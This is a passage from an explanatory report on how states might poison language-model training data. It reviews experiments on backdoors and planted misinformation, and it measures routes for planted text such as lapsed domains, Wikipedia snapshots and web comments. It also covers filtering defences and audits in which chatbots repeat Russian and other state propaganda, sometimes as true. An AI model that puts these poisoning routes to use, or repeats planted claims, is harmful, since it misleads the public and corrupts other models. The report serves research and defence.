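Tian and Rizoiu also tested real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, 183 people faced some form of legal action over fires, and police had charged 24 of them with lighting fires deliberately. The researchers continued a model's training with 100 passages based on the posts, which made up 1.76% of the added text, then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. The claim that people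 had been arrested for arson appeared in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text. Most of the prompts that produced the claim did not mention arson, and the answers often repeated the claim without the false number.

This is closer to what a propagandist wants than a wrong capital city, because the claim appeared in ordinary answers without any cue. But the test covered only one story, and results ranged from 2 to 8 of 12 answers across three training runs. Like Waight and colleagues in their work on Chinese state media, the researchers also took the shortcut of further training an existing model. A model trained on false text late and in a concentrated dose may learn it more easily than one trained on the same text scattered through a whole pretraining corpus. *Layer of Truth* (2025) uses even higher doses. Its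 added training text consists entirely of true and false versions of the same facts, with the false ones making up between 10% and 100%. This is a good way to study how a model handles conflicting claims, but it doesn't show how many web pages a state would need.

A claim's plausibility also seems to matter. *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on documents clearly labelled as false. The labels weakened the effect of outrageous claims but did little against plausible ones, even though the models could recognise the documents as untrustworthy when asked. Labelling a page as state propaganda might therefore not stop a model from absorbing a plausible slant.

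There is good evidence that false text can change what a model tells ordinary users, but no one knows how many documents it takes. The figure of 250 is not a reliable estimate for propaganda. A state would probably need more text on a subject that many others write about, and perhaps much less on an obscure one.

### Making a model worse at everything

A state that wants to slow down a rival's AI industry faces different arithmetic. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how general quality declines as the poisoned share of the data rises. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the data contained poison, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed the rule

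Δ ≈ Cεᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are constants that depend on the model and on how long it has trained.

Under this rule, the damage depends on the share of the corpus that is poisoned. A fixed number of poisoned documents becomes a smaller share as the corpus grows, so it should do less harm to a given model. A large corpus therefore offers some protection, and a saboteur would have to keep adding text to keep the share from falling. To study the effect at all, the researchers needed larger shares of poison than the backdoor experiments used.

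The researchers were puzzled that the exponent a is not a whole number. They prove that if the training objective changes smoothly with the amount of poison, the damage should normally grow with the square of the poisoned share, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. They suggest that the exponent differs because some useful information appears only in rare, extreme examples, and a system that learns from those examples also lets in more poison. They can solve this exactly in a simplified mathematical model, but offer it only as a hypothesis about real language models.

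### Beyond 13 billion parameters

No published experiment appears to have poisoned the pretraining of a model larger than the 13-billion-parameter one that Souly and colleagues used. A year later, Hu and colleagues tested models of up to 4 billion parameters. They expect the leading models, which they describe as orders of magnitude larger, to be at least as vulnerable, because poisoning was more successful on larger models in their tests. They say they could not afford to check.

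Apart from the uncertainty about size, nobody knows how well poison survives the extra stage of training on carefully chosen text that developers such as the Olmo 3 team now add before post-training, as Hu and colleagues point out. That stage might remove a weak effect, much as further clean training weakened the German backdoor.

Only a developer with a very large training budget could settle these questions directly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such developers plant harmless backdoors in their large training runs, at several doses, and check which ones remain at the end.

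## Whether planted text reaches the training data

To poison a model through public text, a state must first get that text into the training data. Researchers had largely ignored this step until *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that it could be cheap. Later studies followed planted text through the filters that developers use and found that a small share survives in public datasets. Nobody has measured how much gets into leading AI companies' private datasets.

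### Lapsed addresses

Some image datasets list only web addresses and captions, so anyone who trains on them has to download the images and gets whatever each address's current owner supplies. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, for $60 a year, someone could have bought enough lapsed addresses to control 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets, each with hundreds of millions of entries. They also bought a few lapsed addresses from each of ten datasets and, without supplying any images, recorded requests from more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

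The team replaced just 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in a private copy of one dataset and trained an image-recognition model on it. The model misidentified a chosen picture 60% of the time.

The $60 figure does not apply to text, because Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, and buying a lapsed address does not change anything it has already saved. Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, told Fast Company Middle East that finding the addresses, buying them and preparing the material would probably take more effort than the result justified. That objection is weaker for a government with paid staff than for a lone troublemaker. But when Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used the method, they found none. The closest match in one dataset was an address that a speculator had bought and filled with advertisements.

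### Copies of Wikipedia

Developers usually train on complete copies of Wikipedia, which appear twice a month, rather than on the live site. Volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, but a false edit that is on the page when the copy is made stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits, without making any edits themselves, that an attacker could have put false edits into 6.5% of English articles in a copy. The estimate assumes that volunteers' usual corrections are the only defence. The researchers expect account bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below that figure. Their estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

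How much planted Wikipedia text matters depends on the model. Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early Google language model, but only a tiny fraction of the training data for Olmo 3. Multilingual datasets tend to rely on Wikipedia more than English ones do.

### What the maintainers changed

The team warned the people responsible for all ten image datasets. Six of the datasets now come with a cryptographic hash of each image, a digital fingerprint that lets a user's software reject a substitute. The check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Three large datasets published after the paper first appeared had no such hashes.

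For Wikipedia, the team suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day so that volunteers' corrections could be applied to it. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to how the copies are made.

Neither remedy would work for Common Crawl. Web pages change all the time for legitimate reasons, so there is no trusted original to compare them with, and Common Crawl has no editors who could spot a false claim.

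### Comments on ordinary web pages

Graf and colleagues studied text that strangers add to other people's pages through comment sections. They estimated the chance that a planted comment ends up in a training corpus by multiplying three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment captured) × P(page survives filtering)

To estimate the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then swapped existing comments for planted ones in saved copies of the pages, without posting anything on a real website. The software that extracts readable text kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that still contained one, 5.5% survived the filters used for Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. The result is

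0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but its measurements support the lower figure.

The planted comments made little difference to whether a page survived the filters. Pages with their original comments survived 7.2% of the time, which the researchers do not consider significantly different from the rate for pages with planted comments. The planted text averaged only 37.5 words, and the filters judge the whole page. The researchers also had an OpenAI model revise comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival.

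If someone tried to comment on every page in Common Crawl, the surviving comments would affect 0.13% of documents, about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. (The figure of 0.04% for Olmo 3 counts tokens in the final training mix, not documents.) No real campaign would try to comment on every page, so the comparison shows how much of the data is exposed and does not predict what a state would achieve. It also counts a page with one planted comment as equal to a whole encyclopedia article.

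In other experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. The researchers estimate that to get that many poisoned pages into a corpus, an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million web pages, most of which would have no comment section. They think automated posting could manage this. But the documents in those experiments were far longer than comments, and they planted gibberish rather than a claim. The estimate therefore shows that 250 poisoned pages could get in, but not that they would have the same effect.

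### Why advertisements do not work

Graf and colleagues found that online advertisements almost never reach the training text, though they look like an easier route because anyone can buy them and they appear on thousands of sites whose owners do not choose them individually. Common Crawl saves a page's code without running it, and advertising networks fill a slot only when a browser runs the code. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements.

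Some crawlers run the code, so the researchers also loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most slots then filled, but usually with content in a separate frame, outside the page's own text. About 5.6% of the slots contained readable text, and none of it came from an advertiser.

### What planted comments did to models

Graf and colleagues also trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on data containing the kind of text they had planted. They set the share of poisoned text directly instead of deriving it from the 0.13% estimate. The text favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and they measured how often a model preferred the favoured company in comparisons it had not seen. Models trained on clean data did so 52% to 55% of the time. When 0.1% of the training tokens were poisoned, the figure rose to between 71% and 74% at every size. Poisoning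 0.001% of the tokens raised it to 63.7% in the largest model.

At the 0.1% dose, clean post-training cut the gap between poisoned and clean models to 7.4 percentage points in the smallest size and 2.6 points in the largest. After post-training, the dose hardly mattered in the largest model, where 0.001% left a gap of 2.3 points. Each score came from 20 comparisons for each of three pairs of companies, so gaps this small could be due to chance. Planted text written as plain prose, which is harder to filter out than text formatted as conversation, left no measurable effect in the largest model.

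The researchers do not explain why the effect shrank with model size. All the models had the same post-training, and the larger ones may have learned more from it, but they did not test this. The largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the trend continues in much larger ones. If it does, comments would be a poor way to spread propaganda, even though some of them reach the training data.

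### Text planted by activists

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found evidence that real crawlers collect deliberately planted text, which simulations can't show. The text came from activists, not states. Some opponents of AI run websites that feed crawlers endless nonsense or plausible text with deliberate errors. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three of these sites, but no planted text from five others that the researchers checked.

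Far less of the text reached a finished dataset. FineWeb, a public training dataset made from Common Crawl, includes 2025 crawls that captured one of the sites. Two of those crawls had captured 36 of the site's pages, and the researchers found one of these pages in the parts of FineWeb drawn from them. Its timestamp matched that of the archived copy to the second.

The researchers also ran the activists' output through three sets of filters that developers have published. Text with deliberate errors survived 0.1%, 13.0% or 50.8% of the time, depending on the set. Computer code from the same service survived 93.6% of the time, even though about two thirds of the pieces the researchers checked by hand contained errors. Ordinary code from the software-sharing site GitHub survived 95.0% of the time.

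When the filters removed the false text, it was usually because of its form. Most removals came from a single rule about how many words contain letters, and that rule removed genuine technical documentation even more often. A classifier trained to recognise educational pages gave the false text a slightly higher average score than it gave ordinary FineWeb pages. This is a problem for developers who rely on such filters against propaganda, because a state can easily publish articles that look like normal news.

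### What the estimates leave out

All these survival rates come from public filters. The leading companies use their own, so a page in Common Crawl may never reach their models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's digital forensics team, found Russian propaganda in Common Crawl but could not get a Meta model to reproduce text from one Russian operation, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta filters its data before training and may have removed those pages, but the test is only weak evidence that it did, since a model can learn from a page without being able to reproduce it.

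Web pages are also only one source of training data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists books and synthetic data among the others, and some developers pay publishers for licensed text. Planted web text makes up a smaller share of such a mixture than of a corpus taken almost entirely from Common Crawl.

Synthetic data may dilute propaganda less than expected, because developers produce some of it by having a model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this kind of rewriting on pages with planted text. It destroyed almost all of the gibberish, and only 6.7% of the cues for a harmful-request backdoor survived. But the claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents. A rewriting model is supposed to preserve what a page says, including false claims written in good English.

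Graf and colleagues' estimate for comments counts every page with comments as open to planting, but most of the comment pages in their survey had no form that anyone could use without an account. They acknowledge that protections against automated posting, which do not show up in a saved page, could make the true figure lower. The estimate also does not account for detection. A campaign across hundreds of thousands of pages would give spam filters and site owners many chances to notice it, and developers could then remove the text before training.

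Other omissions make the estimate too low for some attackers. It assumes an attacker who knows little about the developer when choosing pages, but developers of open models publish their sources and filters. That information could help an attacker choose better, though nobody has measured by how much. Planted text could also make up a larger share of the available text in languages with little text online.

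### Blocking the source

Encryption and access controls protect data from intruders, but they don't stop a developer from collecting poisoned text from the open web. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, concludes that training data needs kinds of filters that existing security standards do not adequately cover. Filters based on a page's form miss fluent falsehoods, so one alternative is to filter pages by their source.

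*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, filtered the training data for a 30-billion-parameter model that covers 34 European languages. The team first removed blacklisted web domains in every language. The blacklist included the Pravda network and Russian state outlets under European Union sanctions. The team treats compliance with those sanctions as a legal obligation, not an editorial decision.

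The remaining Russian text contained a lot of anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western propaganda, so the team used software to sort the text into 200 groups by topic. They then removed the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, about 5% of the Russian documents. The team argues that Russian text needs special treatment because Russian law punishes public opposition to the war in Ukraine with up to 15 years in prison. Most Russian-language web text comes from inside Russia, so it would lean towards the government's view of the war even if nobody had planted anything.

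A topic filter can't distinguish propaganda from criticism of it. An exiled journalist's report on the war and a state broadcaster's version use many of the same words, so the filter is likely to remove both. Bergmanis and colleagues admit they may have lost social and cultural nuance, including public discussion on forums. The problem extends beyond Russian, since aggressive filtering can also remove minority dialects and specialised technical writing, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*.

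Nobody knows what Tilde gained in return, because the team could not afford to train a second model without the filter for comparison and ran no tests for political bias. The team warns that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda. The filter could even make the model easier to influence on the subjects the filter covers, because the training data would contain fewer honest Russian texts to offset any propaganda that gets through.

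Blocking domains is more precise than blocking topics, but it works only when the developer knows who runs a site, and new sites can appear faster than anyone lists them. It also doesn't stop planted comments on a respectable newspaper's page or false edits to Wikipedia. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training or filtering them separately from the rest of the page. They also suggest comparing copies of a page from different crawls and treating newly added comments with more suspicion. Removing all comments would keep every planted one out of the training data, but it would also discard the useful ones.

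## Whether states already shape what models learn

Public training datasets already contain a lot of text that governments wrote or scripted. Experiments show that such text can change a model's answers, and there is indirect evidence that it has changed the answers of widely used chatbots. Governments seem to have published most of it for other reasons, although researchers suspect Russia of trying to influence models, and a contractor working for Israel has put that aim in writing.

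### Chinese state news in public datasets

The most thorough research concerns China. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues report six studies. They first collected what they call state-coordinated media, meaning news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. The collection held 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

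In the first study, the team looked for this text in the nearly 190 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset made from Common Crawl. Two documents counted as a match if they shared so many five-word sequences that human readers generally suspected copying. More than 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword.

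Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked all of those sites would still collect most of the matching text.

The team found about 41 times as many documents that matched state-coordinated media as documents from the Chinese Wikipedia site. That comparison includes copies of state text anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. When the team looked for copied text from both sources, the ratio was 12 to 1.

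OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so in the second study the team tested whether the companies' models had memorised state text. It took 1,000 phrases typical of state-coordinated media, each 20 words long, and gave five commercial models the first half of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web text, so they had probably seen the state text in training. The test does not show whether this text affected their answers about politics.

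### What the text does to a model

The third study is the only one that changed a model's training data, so it provides the best evidence of cause and effect. The team started with Llama 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model from Meta whose original training data included very little Chinese. They continued training separate copies on scripted news, on unscripted articles about similar subjects from state-controlled media, and on other Chinese web pages. Every copy then had the same post-training in English.

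After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese about China's politics that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would have meant no difference. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less, so the effect did not come only from learning more Chinese. Asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model said yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model called China a democratic country.

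The experiment probably overstates how much the same number of articles would affect a commercial model, because Llama 2 was trained on the state text last. The researchers present the result as a plausible mechanism and say they do not know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

For commercial models, the team compared answers in different languages. A model draws more on Chinese training text when it answers in Chinese, so Chinese state media should affect its Chinese answers more than its English ones. In the fourth study, the team asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers to hide which language each was written in. Nine research assistants then chose the answer more favourable to the subject of the question. For questions about China, they chose the answer originally in Chinese 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions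 about other subjects. With an AI model as the judge, the figures for four commercial models ranged from 68.8% to 88.2%.

The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real people had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. Together, the fourth and fifth studies show that changing the language of a question changes the answer, but not that state media is the reason. People writing in Chinese may simply be more positive about China than people writing in English, even without government involvement. Censorship could also produce the difference, even without scripted articles, by removing criticism that a model would otherwise have learned.

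The sixth study is correlational and covers 37 countries, including Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Poland, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their main language. Four models answered questions about each country's leaders and institutions in that language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language favoured the people in power. For the countries with the freest press, answers were similar in both languages or slightly less favourable in the local one.

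The trend did not appear when the team used the same languages to ask about the United States and China. This makes it unlikely that some languages produce more flattering answers about everyone. But countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, and a correlation across 37 countries cannot isolate the effect of state media. The team says that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argues that state control of the media best explains them all.

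Most of the models in the studies were out of date by the time the paper appeared, so the team repeated the memorisation test and the comparisons between Chinese and English and between countries on newer models, including some from DeepSeek and xAI. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (Good Authority, 2026) reports that the findings held. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the link between press freedom and favourable answers appeared across 38 countries. The repeated tests show that the patterns have lasted, but add little about what causes them.

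The team believes governments' influence so far has been "indirect and unintentional", and told Good Authority that it had no evidence of past deliberate attempts. China's propaganda officials scripted newspaper articles to influence newspaper readers. Without an intention to change a model, this is not poisoning, even if the effect on the model is the same. The team expects governments to start trying to influence models deliberately, if they have not already, because its findings give them a reason to.

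### State media from 136 countries

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 118 million state media articles, in 114 languages, in FineWeb and its non-English companion dataset. Their definition of state media covers any news outlet that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, so it includes the BBC as well as the Russian broadcaster RT. They separated outlets whose editorial content the state controls from independent ones.

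Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English-language state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Over the same period, state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages, so propaganda is not taking over the training data. The recent jump in the controlled outlets' share happened mainly because independent outlets began to block crawlers in late 2024, not because governments published more. The number of pages from independent outlets in the dataset fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less.

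Part of the 93% depends on how the researchers classified outlets. They applied 2025 labels to every year, and those labels count the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, as controlled. Under the 2022 labels, when the agency still counted as independent, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

State media makes up a larger share of the pages in languages with little text online, including 17.8% in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. A high share is not always a sign of propaganda. State media also supplies 7.7% of the pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, and all of those pages come from independent outlets.

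The figure for Chinese is 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The two teams used different datasets and counted different things. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own sites, while most of the matches in CulturaX were copies on other sites. Counting by web address can therefore miss most of the state text in a dataset.

Li and colleagues show what is in the data, but they did not train any models on the articles, so their work does not show how the articles affect what a model learns. They did test retrieval, and found that when a model looked up a country's state media before answering a question about a territorial dispute, its answer moved towards that country's claim. The effect was strongest with articles in English, which governments publish mainly for foreigners.

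### The Pravda network

Most accusations of deliberate poisoning concern the Pravda network. According to Danshyna, in *Don't ask ChatGPT*, the French agency VIGINUM has linked the network to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 3.6 million articles published by the network in 2024. They concluded that it aims to influence the answers of AI models rather than reach human readers.

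Some of the evidence for this comes from a January 2025 speech to a conference of Russian officials, in which John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, said that by promoting Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, uses the term "LLM grooming" for the mass publication of propaganda to influence language models. DFRLab considers the network "almost certainly" intended to shape models' responses, and found that crawlers can easily read its sites.

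Russia has a plausible motive too. Riddle, a site that publishes analysis of Russian politics, points out that Russia has no globally competitive model of its own and cannot control how Western ones work. In its view, Moscow can only contaminate the data and hope that models absorb it.

This is circumstantial evidence. Dougan's speech shows that Russian officials had heard the idea, but it is not a plan for the network. Publishers who want visitors from search engines also make their sites easy to crawl. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, also note that Russian campaigns often overstate their influence to confuse researchers and justify their budgets.

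NewsGuard's audit did at least show that chatbots repeat the network's claims. *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* (Shumlianskyi, 2025) reports that NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network's 150 sites had promoted, and that the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. NewsGuard's later audit, *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), put the failure rate at 24%, but this included cases in which a chatbot did not answer.

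Neither figure shows that a model learned anything from the network. Sadeghi and Blachez themselves describe it as infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve.

### Traces in the archive and in one model

DFRLab searched Common Crawl for evidence about training. The entire archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab calls this number paltry compared with the billions of pages in the archive, but expects it to skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy.

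It could not test that prediction because the training data of the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles. There is good evidence that the network's text is in a major source of training data, but no direct evidence that it has changed a model.

The researchers tested older propaganda instead. They gave the model the opening of an article and checked whether it could supply the rest. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 RT article that made false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved the article at least 17 times that year. The model had almost certainly trained on a copy, but this doesn't show that it would repeat the article's claims when a user asks about the subject.

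The same test found no trace of Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian operation Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl had archived it. It also found no articles from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media through sites under other names. Common Crawl had saved many Glassbridge pages, but the ones DFRLab checked contained no article text because the sites load their articles with code that the crawler does not run. If the firms had been writing for language models, they would probably have noticed this, so they were more likely writing for people.

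The model did reproduce a press release that had appeared on Glassbridge sites, in which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN promoted a documentary about the Iraq War. Companies usually send press releases to many sites at once, so the model could have learned this one elsewhere. DFRLab concludes that the success of such efforts varies greatly and often depends on chance.

### Gaps in the news

Some researchers accept that chatbots occasionally repeat Russian propaganda but doubt that grooming is the cause. They suggest the cause is data voids, subjects on which so little reliable text exists that propaganda dominates what a model can find. A chatbot that searches for an obscure rumour, for example, may find only the sites that invented it.

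Alyukov and colleagues tested the two explanations in April 2025. They put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited the Pravda network, and four of those used it to support a false claim.

The questions that produced these citations fit the data-void explanation. Fourteen of the citations came from NewsGuard's questions, which the researchers consider unusually specific, and the other 20 came from questions that closely followed obscure Pravda stories. The researchers reasoned that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared for all kinds of questions, including those about well-known false claims.

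They also objected that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions or its scoring rules, and that it counted some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation.

But the study used only 13 questions, and the researchers call it preliminary. It also tests whether grooming succeeded, not whether anyone attempted it. A propagandist could create a data void by inventing an event that no reliable outlet will cover. The researchers think this is unlikely for the Pravda network, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not other media have covered the subject.

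The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) shows how often chatbots can repeat contested or false claims when reliable coverage is missing. It tested them on subjects chosen because Kremlin-aligned sites promote them and mainstream media barely mention them. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated such claims in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. Of the answers that repeated a claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true.

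One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it had not. Claude reported the Russian defence ministry's claim and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral was asked eight times and gave a different answer each time. In some answers it stated the capture as fact, and in at least one it found no evidence for it.

GDI also had Claude answer some questions with 191 suspect sites excluded from its searches. The sites almost disappeared from the results, but there was no clear change in how often Claude's answers agreed with the claims. The test compared only 34 pairs of answers, too few to show whether the claims were reaching Claude by some other route.

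Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports a similar test by the British think tank Demos. It asked five models about 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary company. One claim was that Ukraine was using dead soldiers in meat products. The models endorsed the group's material or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6% of answers, and rejected or debunked the claims in some way in 52%. OpenAI objected that the OpenAI model Demos tested had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT, and has since been retired.

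### Ordinary questions and Russian sources

Audits of strange claims reveal little about what most users see. The largest audit, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), used a wider range of questions. Their software wrote 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine, put them to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Even on questions about narratives the Kremlin was promoting, fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with those narratives, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view also questioned it.

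Greene and Shapiro think that earlier audits exaggerated the problem mainly because they were too small. The preprint of their study, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, adds that earlier researchers did not make clear how they chose their questions. Greene and Shapiro's low figure is compatible with the 70% that GDI found, because GDI deliberately asked about subjects with almost no reliable coverage. A chatbot will seldom give propaganda when asked how the war started, but it might when asked about a rumour from one village.

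AI search assistants cite Russian sources much more often in some languages than in others. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, studied 18,263 answers from four assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. They work at the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga that NATO accredits but does not command. The assistants cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. During Sweden's election the same year, the figure for answers in Russian was 20.9%.

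These results are evidence against a successful campaign by the Pravda network, which accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations. Most of the others were to openly Russian state media and institutions. Such citations did not become more frequent before the Latvian election, although one might expect an increase in a coordinated operation. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame the way assistants select sources.

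But the results do not fit the idea of data voids either, because the hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, where an assistant had plenty of alternatives. More likely, an assistant answering in Russian looks for pages in Russian, and the Russian state publishes many of them. ISD, a research institute that studies extremism and disinformation, found something similar in five other European languages. Almost a fifth of the answers that four chatbots gave about the invasion of Ukraine cited sources ISD attributed to the Russian state, and questions biased towards Russia were more likely to produce these citations.

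A chatbot can cite a source without adopting its claims. The assistants in the Latvian study generally gave factual answers, although they rarely disclosed a source's links to a state.

All of these audits examined chatbots' answers or citations, and most of the propaganda they traced came through retrieval. This is good reason to doubt that chatbots repeat Kremlin claims mainly because somebody has altered their training. The audits can't rule out a smaller effect on what the models learned, and they provide even less evidence about future models trained on the pages that Common Crawl has saved since 2024.

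### Sites that Israel pays for

The best documentary evidence of intent concerns Israel. In August 2026, The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026) exposed the Hanover Institute, a website that had published 124 reports, totalling more than 560,000 words, in nine days. According to Wullman's *124 reports in nine days* (2026), the reports covered subjects such as Gaza, genocide and antisemitism, and the site used technology designed to get chatbots to cite its pages.

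Further details come from SecurityLab's *Israel Is Funding Content for AI* (2026), a Russian news report that draws on the Guardian's investigation. Nearly every headline on the site was a question someone might ask a chatbot. According to American records, Piro, the company behind the site, had registered as an agent for LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency, working through an advertising firm. Two orders to Piro totaled $1 million. The site later disclosed the funding but maintained that its sponsor did not choose topics or approve conclusions.

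In a test, ChatGPT with web search returned several of the reports, but with a warning that the site's origins and funding were in dispute. There is no evidence that any of the reports have entered a model's training data.

A second Israeli campaign had a more explicit written purpose. Clock Tower X, a company owned by Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former campaign manager, built ten websites about Israel. According to SecurityLab, the tasks in its contract include creating sites and content that can influence how GPT words its answers. Common Crawl captured pages from these sites 912 times between January and June 2026, and Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini cited the sites in some tests.

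The contract shows that influencing a chatbot was a goal of the work, which nobody has shown as directly for the Pravda network. It does not show whether the company hoped to do this through training or retrieval, and the results in Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini could all come from retrieval. In China's case, researchers have found large amounts of state text in training data and have shown how it could change a model, but they have found no sign that China published it to influence models.

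Other governments may be doing the same with less publicity. Iran and North Korea use AI to write and translate propaganda, but Riddle reports that nobody has uncovered a large effort by either to contaminate the models.

### Backdoors

There appears to be no public case of a state planting a backdoor through web data. The state material these investigations found is propaganda, which is suited to belief manipulation.

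In these investigations, however, researchers asked chatbots about politics or searched datasets for text from outlets they already knew, so they would have found a backdoor only by chance. A government that planted one would also have little reason to put it on a website known for propaganda. The lack of a known case is therefore only weak evidence that no government has tried.

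## The view that poisoning is lawful sabotage, close to espionage

The law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen think a government could poison a rival's training data without breaking international law. They make the case in a book chapter, *"Attacking" Big Data* (2023), which they summarised for the Lieber Institute in 2024. They mainly consider sabotaging China's AI research by poisoning data that Chinese developers already hold, so their argument covers more intrusive operations than publishing text on the open web.

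They first ask whether China has done anything that would justify sabotage as self-defence or as a countermeasure. In their view, China's AI research is very unlikely to count as an armed attack and in most cases does not break the rule against intervention. The sabotage would therefore have to be lawful without either justification.

Corn and Jensen think poisoning is unlikely to be a use of force. They find no rule that makes cyber sabotage wrongful in itself, and compare it to espionage in this respect. They see the ban on intervention as the main remaining obstacle, but think a carefully designed operation could be lawful if it avoided coercing China in its protected affairs. They add that they are "not advocating for such actions".

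This argument assumes that states may do whatever international law does not forbid, so a single overlooked prohibition could defeat it. The chapter covers sovereignty, but the summary does not discuss whether violating another state's sovereignty is unlawful in itself. Wheatley's *Election Hacking, the Rule of Sovereignty, and Deductive Reasoning* describes Corn as a prominent sceptic of any such rule for cyber operations.

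### When sabotage is force

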